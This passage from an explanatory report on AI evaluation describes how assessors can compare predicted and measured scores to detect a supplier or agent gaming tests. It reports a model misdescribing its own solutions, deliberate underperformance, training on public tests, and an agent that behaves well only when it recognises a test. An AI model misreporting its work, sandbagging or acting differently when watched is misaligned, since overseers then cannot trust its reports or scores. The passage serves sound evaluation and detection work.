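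METR's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers also rested partly on a questionnaire and an interview. Neither summary contains evidence that Anthropic distorted its answers, and METR disclosed the arrangement. But an assessor who uses such a summary to predict another system's abilities should not treat it as fully independent of the developer.

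### What a gap between prediction and test can expose

The same predictions can help catch a supplier that manipulates its results. Suppose a predictor uses the agent's published scores to estimate that the agent will fail 1% of the bank's private scenarios. The assessor draws 300 of them at random, and the agent fails 15, or 5%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 15 or more failures would be less than one in a million.

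The gap may exist because the supplier trained the agent on the public tests, published only the flattering scores or submitted a different version for testing. The predictor may also be wrong. The assessor can narrow down the cause by rewording the public test items and running them again. If the agent fails far more of the reworded items than of the originals, it has probably learned the originals rather than the behaviour they test.

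She also needs to know how large the gap usually is without deception. Several methods' predictions were off by 10 points or more for systems stronger than the source systems, so a gap of that size would be unremarkable for a new frontier model. It would be more suspicious for an ordinary agent that resembles its predecessors. Comparing the gap with the predictor's past errors on similar systems is therefore more useful than choosing a threshold in advance.

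Unexpectedly good results deserve the same attention. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most of peralice's test environments that peralice first suspected the few reported cases were grading errors. The surprise didn't prove that anything was wrong, but it prompted a closer look, which showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, stating slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

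METR made a comparison of this kind in June 2026, when its 38 difficult software tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. It judged the results to be roughly in line with the trend in earlier models. A score far below the trend would have been a reason to look for refusals, a faulty test setup or deliberate underperformance.

A supplier that expects such comparisons can try to keep its results consistent, but this makes cheating harder. Hiding one dangerous skill may require lowering the scores on every related test, including some that the supplier would like to advertise. But the comparison finds nothing if the same distortion affects both the prediction and the test result. An agent that recognises every test and behaves well during it will match its prediction, and the bank would need records of how the agent treats real customers to see that it behaves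 differently with them.
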